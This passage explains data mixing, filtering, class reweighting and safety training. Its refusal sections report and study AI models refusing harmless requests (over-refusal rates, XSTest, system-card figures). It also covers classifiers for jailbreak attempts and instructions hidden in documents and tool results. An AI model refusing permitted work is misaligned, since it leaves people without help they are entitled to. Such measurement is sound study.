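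| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The developers raised the share of code almost fivefold and that of mathematical web pages sevenfold. They tried not to repeat any source more than about four to seven times. Among the web pages, they also gave much more weight to those about science and software. In tests with models of 1 billion parameters, the new mix of web subjects improved performance on most of the 54 tasks and slightly reduced it on 13.

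After pretraining, the developers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens from a much more skewed mix, with about 27% web pages, 20% code and 19% synthetic mathematics. To measure the trade-offs, they also tried two more extreme mixes. One replaced mathematics, code and worked reasoning with more web text, question answering and instructions, and the other replaced question answering and instructions with more mathematics, code and reasoning.

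| Late-stage mix | Science, multiple choice | Other subjects, multiple choice | Other question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Balanced (chosen) | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |
| No question answering or instructions | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |

The balanced mix scored about 30 points higher than the first mix in mathematics and 19 points higher in code, with almost no loss on the other tasks. The third mix, which was skewed further, gained only another 3.5 points in mathematics and 4.4 in code, and lost 4 to 8 points on the other tasks.

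Some of the gain in mathematics may come from training on problems that resemble the test. For one part of the late-stage data, the developers generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in a mathematics benchmark. A model trained on such data probably learns mathematics, but it also picks up the benchmark's style.

The best mix can also change between training stages. The proportions of web subjects that helped in pretraining were no better than natural proportions in the late stage, so the developers stopped using them there.

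### Filtering and rare knowledge

Developers also change the mix by removing text, which gives it a weight of zero. The Olmo 3 team started with 253 billion web documents and removed about 85% of them using simple rules against spam, very short pages and languages other than English. The language rule was meant to exclude all Swahili web pages, for example.

After removing duplicates, the developers scored the remaining documents with a classifier. Its examples of good text came from chatbot conversations and answers to questions posted online, and its examples of poor text were ordinary web pages. This brings the training data closer to what people ask a chatbot. But a document with rare knowledge, such as a list of place names in a local dialect, may not resemble a helpful answer and may get a low score.

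Filtering is not always worth that risk. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it helped mainly with noisy data and did little for clean data.

Rare knowledge is hard to protect because each piece of it has little effect on average performance. Suppose 10,000 subjects each appear in a single document and each account for 0.001% of users' questions. Removing one document affects at most 0.001% of questions, which no ordinary test would detect, but removing all 10,000 affects up to 10%.

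A better filter won't always solve the problem. In *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) studied filters that keep a fixed fraction of the training examples, less than a third, and may use a separate validation set to choose them. They constructed classification problems in which training on a well-chosen subset of that size gives almost perfect results, as does training on all the data. But they proved that for any filter and any learning method, the error stays above a fixed level on at least one of these problems, unless the validation set is much larger than the training set.

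The problems contain about as many rare groups as training examples, and the test uses only some of these groups. Someone who knew which groups the test uses could keep just the examples needed for them, but a filter without that knowledge would have to preserve the information about all the groups. Rules determine some of the groups' labels from others, but about a third of the labels are independent. A subset with less than a third of the examples cannot contain all the independent labels.

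In exact terms, if the filter keeps a fraction λ of n training examples and has v validation examples, the expected error is at least

[λ·(1/3 − λ)² / 264] · n / (n + v)

The last factor is one half when the validation set is as large as the training set, and one tenth when it is nine times as large. The tasks that developers use to judge a filter are tiny compared with trillions of training tokens, so the factor would be close to 1. But the first factor is very small. With λ = 0.1, it guarantees an error of only about 0.002%. The result shows that more training data or a better filter won't eliminate the problem, but it gives little indication of how large the problem is in practice.

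It is also a worst case that assumes no bad data, whereas much of the web is spam or duplicated text that is better left out of training. Inane and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of choosing a subset that produces nearly the same model as the full data would. Their method did about as well as existing ones on two standard image datasets. None of these studies measured how much rare knowledge a language model loses in this way.

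### Rare classes in reinforcement learning

The imbalance can continue after pretraining. Developers often fine-tune a model to imitate correct answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for producing correct answers of its own. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

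GRPO treats every question alike, so common classes produce most of the changes to the model. Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, give more weight to classes that are both rare and poorly recognized. Before reinforcement learning starts, they calculate a score for each class:

t = [(average number of examples per class / number of examples of this class) · error rate]^γ

They divide this score by the median over all classes and, if the result is greater than 1, multiply the class's advantages by it. Other classes keep their original advantages.

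Suppose classes have 50 training images on average, the median of the expression in square brackets is 0.5, and γ is 0.75. A class with 10 images and an error rate of 60% has a value of (50/10) × 0.6 = 3, so its weight is (3/0.5)^0.75, or about 3.8. A class that is just as rare but has an error rate of 10% has a value of 0.5, so its weight is 1 and it gets no extra weight.

Park and colleagues tested this on a vision-language model that names species in photographs. Each table cell gives the score on rare classes, then the score on all classes. The scores are accuracies except for pests, where the model also had to locate each insect and the score reflects both missed insects and false detections.

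| Species | Imitation only | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO, classes sampled equally | TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrels | 42.9 / 57.4 | 42.1 / 59.3 | 52.4 / 62.0 | 48.4 / 62.7 |
| Damselflies | 43.5 / 57.0 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 47.8 / 57.5 | 46.4 / 59.0 |
| Birds | 65.8 / 78.2 | 67.9 / 79.2 | 71.3 / 79.3 | 70.7 / 79.9 |
| Pests | 23.8 / 48.9 | 23.5 / 49.8 | 31.2 / 49.6 | 27.7 / 50.7 |

Ordinary GRPO raised scores on the rare classes only for birds. Sampling all classes equally raised rare-class scores the most, but it lowered scores on the most common classes by about 2 to 3 points compared with ordinary GRPO. TARS lowered those common-class scores by at most 0.1 points and had the best overall score each time.

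Some of these differences are based on very few images. The percentages for rare squirrels are consistent with a test set of 42 photographs. If so, the gain of TARS over ordinary GRPO is between two and three photographs, averaged over three training runs. The pattern is the same on all four datasets, which is better evidence than any single number.

The experiments covered image recognition, where every example has a class label and a program can check the answer. To use TARS for rare subjects in text, a developer would need similar labels and rewards. The model must also get the answer right at least occasionally. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and a larger weight has no effect. Among the rare squirrels, the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers in 59% of cases before reinforcement learning began, so TARS had nonzero advantages to amplify. For a class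 that the model never recognises, the developer would first have to teach the model by imitation, which again requires examples.

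## Refusals in language models: training on rare harmful requests

Most requests to language models are harmless, so general instruction datasets contain few harmful ones. A model trained only on these datasets learns to follow almost any instruction. Developers correct this by adding harmful requests paired with refusals, at a far higher rate than in normal use. If they add too many, the model also refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The two kinds of request can be hard to tell apart. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but it shares most of its words with a question about killing a person.

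### Adding safety examples to instruction data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model several times on the same 20,000 general instructions, adding between 0 and 2,000 safety examples. To make these examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, rephrased them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of which were refusals.

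Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples (0.5% of the data) made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2% to 5%) reduced the harm substantially. With 2,000 (9%), scores on three standard question-answering tests fell by at most about 0.3 points.

The drawback was exaggerated caution toward harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model with 2,000 safety examples responded this way to more than half of the 50 such questions tested. The standard tests did not detect the problem, presumably because they contain hardly any questions of this kind.

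Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few harmless examples with alarming words. If nearly every training example that mentions shooting comes with a refusal, the word predicts the right answer almost as well as the meaning does. A 9% share might do less damage alongside more varied harmless examples, so the experiment doesn't show that 9% is too much in general.

The form of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. When the team trained the model on the original questions instead of the versions rephrased as instructions, it refused harmful instructions less reliably. Training on an even mix of questions and instructions worked better than training on questions alone.

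### Testing for over-refusal

The 50 harmless questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full version has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about history. It also has 200 harmful prompts, most of which differ from the harmless ones by a few words. The harmful prompts are needed to detect a model that answers everything, since it would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

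The researchers read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model might decline to help somebody kill time at an airport, then suggest ways to pass the time there. The table gives the results for harmless prompts. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before the conversation.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
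|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Mistral 7B rarely refused harmless prompts, but without the safety prompt it also complied with extremely harmful ones. GPT-4 refused all but one of the harmful prompts. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals by more than half without retraining, so the training mix was not the only cause of over-refusal.

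Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", in which models react too strongly to particular words. This is a spurious correlation like the one in Waterbirds, except that the model relies on a word such as "kill" instead of the water behind the bird. But lexical overfitting may not fully explain over-refusal, because when Llama 2 refused questions about violence in video games, it had in most cases identified them as questions about a game.

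*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends this kind of test to 580 single prompts, labelled with the words likely to trigger a refusal, and adds a second test with longer conversations.

A low over-refusal rate means little without the results on harmful prompts. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned to give psychologically informed refusals. This version refused only 3.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, fewer than the original model, but it also refused only 17% of the harmful ones, compared with 59% for the original. It handled requests like those in its training data well, but probably treated most of XSTest's harmful prompts as outside that area.

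*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models for unsafe output and for refusals of harmless prompts. Llama models suppressed more unsafe output but refused more harmless prompts, while DeepSeek and Qwen models did the reverse. These tendencies persisted across model sizes and generations, which suggests they come more from the later stages of training than from the network's design. The models often refused harmless prompts about prominent racial and religious groups, but gave much weaker protection against attacks on disabled people. An uneven supply of safety examples across groups could produce this pattern, but so could other parts of training.

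### Refusal rates in 2026

Companies now publish how often their own models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report released with the model in September, covers both kinds of request in seven languages, and the harmless ones all concern sensitive subjects. The table compares each model with and without the system prompt of Anthropic's chat app, Claude.ai.

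| Model | Harmful requests handled badly, model alone | Same, in the app | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Same, in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The grading of responses to harmful requests was deliberately strict. Many responses that counted as failures discouraged the harmful activity but still included practical details.

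For all four models, the app's system prompt reduced harmful responses and increased over-refusal. With Fable 5.1, it prevented about 4.9 harmful responses per 100 harmful requests and added 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless ones. If the app receives more than about 14 harmless requests on sensitive subjects for each harmful one, the system prompt adds more wrong refusals than it prevents harmful responses. It may still be worth using, since a harmful response can do much more damage than a refusal.

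Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced.

A better model can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI built its main safety tests from real conversations that its existing models had handled poorly. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", because the tests deliberately overrepresent difficult cases.

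### Why most refusals can be wrong

Developers often add a separate classifier, or filter, to block requests it classifies as harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares the filter's results on a balanced test with its results on a million requests in actual use.

| | Balanced test | Actual use |
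|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 10 | 9,990 |
| Share of stopped requests that were harmless | 1% | 91% |

In the balanced test, the filter is 97% accurate and almost everything it stops is harmful. In use, about 91% of its refusals are wrong, although both of its error rates are the same as in the test. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests it wrongly stops, the share of refusals that are wrong is

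(1 − π)·f / [(1 − π)·f + π·c]

Catching every harmful request would barely change the 91%, but lowering f from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to 51%. If a filter trained on balanced data reports probabilities, they need the same odds correction as those from a clinical model trained on balanced data.

A filter can be worth using even if most of its refusals are wrong. This one stops 9,990 harmless requests and 950 harmful ones, or about 10.5 harmless requests for every harmful one. It does more good than harm if answering a harmful request is more than about 10.5 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

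Developers can also reduce the harm done by wrong refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's filters stop a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A user whose harmless question is stopped then gets a somewhat weaker answer rather than none.

### Filters tested on unfamiliar datasets

The example assumed that the filter's error rates are the same in use as in testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that they can be much higher in use. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to get around a model's safety training and instructions hidden in documents. The classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt.

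Fomin first split each dataset into training and test sets, as is usual. A classifier using activations from Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996, meaning it almost always scored a malicious prompt higher than a harmless one. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. The AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

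The table gives accuracy for the six datasets that have official test sets. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset included in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
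| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron consists of ordinary business emails, so every error on it is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when they did not. On Dolly, another harmless dataset, the rate was only 0.4% even when Fomin left Dolly out of the training data. A filter's false-alarm rate therefore depends on what harmless text people send.

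At its default threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 6.8% of all harmless prompts in left-out datasets and caught 71% of attempts to get around safety training. If such attempts made up 47% of all prompts, as malicious prompts do in the benchmark, about 10% of the prompts it flagged would be harmless. If they made up one prompt in 1,000, about 99% of the flagged prompts would be harmless.

The usual test gives good results partly because the datasets are easy to recognise. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using the raw activations, and 97% using a version separated into more interpretable features. As in the naming game with image datasets, high accuracy doesn't by itself prove harm. But six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly just by recognising the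 dataset. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

### Why reweighting did not help

Fomin tried several ways of reweighting the training data:

- Weighting each example by one divided by the size of its dataset, so that all datasets counted equally, lowered performance on left-out datasets by 1.0 point.
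- Using the square root of the size instead, which is a milder correction, lowered it by 0.5 points.
- Balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8 points.
- Further balancing of harmful and harmless prompts changed it by at most 0.1 points.

Reweighting weakens a spurious correlation by giving more weight to exceptions, such as the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. A dataset with only malicious prompts has no exceptions, so its style and formatting always go with the answer "malicious", whatever weight it is given. Reweighting also cannot supply the style of a dataset that is missing from training, just as it could not supply the missing hurricanes.

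Fomin also tried removing information about which dataset a prompt came from. Each prompt's activations are 4,096 numbers, which define a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Fomin found the 16 directions in this space that best distinguished the datasets, removed them and retrained the safety classifier. Performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one dataset of emails containing hidden instructions and falling by 34 points on one with instructions hidden in the results of software tools.

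This suggests that some of the directions that identify a dataset also help to identify malicious prompts. For example, an unusual format may be an accident of how somebody collected the data or a real sign of an attack, and the same internal feature can reflect both. These 16 directions also accounted for 9.2% of the safety classifier's weights, measured by size, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Most of the weight was still in other directions, and Fomin notes that the overlap doesn't prove a causal link.

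The best of the study's seven remedies, removing 22 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, improved the result by only 0.7 points. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so other settings could do better. The reweighting tests also used only one language model.

### Harmless look-alikes, real traffic and natural frequencies

Training data that overrepresent harmful requests also need harmless examples that resemble them, to show the model the exceptions. Bianchi and colleagues saw the benefit in the model they used to score harmfulness. It had been trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and it rated even ordinary helpful responses as harmful. After they added 2,000 ordinary examples with a harmfulness score of zero, it gave ordinary responses low scores and still scored the safety-trained models as less harmful.

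*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) proposes contrastive training, which teaches a model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar. Anthropic used a related remedy for Fable 5's biology filter. According to *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company wrote more detailed rules about which uses are harmless, asked experts for comments and retrained the filter on new data based on those rules. The new filter stops far fewer harmless biology requests and, according to Anthropic, still generally stops harmful ones and dual-use research. This is better evidence than the scoring model because the filter is in actual use, but Anthropic assessed its own product. Look-alike examples also cover only the kinds of resemblance the developer thought of.

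Data from real use can include harmless requests that nobody would have thought to write. Fomin's results on Enron suggest how much such data can help in training. Including emails from the same source reduced false alarms from 17.4% to 0.8%, which is probably close to the best case because the training and test emails came from the same collection.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's filters on real traffic. It sampled cybersecurity-related sessions with earlier models and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive, such as fixing known security flaws. The filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Real traffic is less useful for learning to recognise harmful requests, because it contains few of them.

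Even a good filter can trigger at very different rates depending on the mix of requests. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that they triggered on about 8% of the tasks in its general benchmark, and another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, because calculating one requires knowing which requests were harmful.

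A test at natural frequencies measures wrong refusals on the mix of prompts users send. XSTest cannot do this because its harmless prompts are written to look harmful. It is also small for this purpose, since even zero refusals on its 250 harmless prompts would only show, by the rule of three, that the refusal rate for such prompts is below about 1.2%.

But a natural sample usually contains too few harmful requests to show reliably how often a filter misses them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful ones, and a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests has a 60% chance of catching all ten. Developers can instead measure f on ordinary traffic and c on a separate collection of harmful requests, then combine them with an estimate of π.

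Developers can also check a random sample of the requests that the filter stopped. If 91% of refusals are wrong, about 182 of 200 sampled requests will be harmless, so developers can estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about four percentage points without knowing π. The sample excludes harmful requests that the filter let through, so developers still have to look for those separately.
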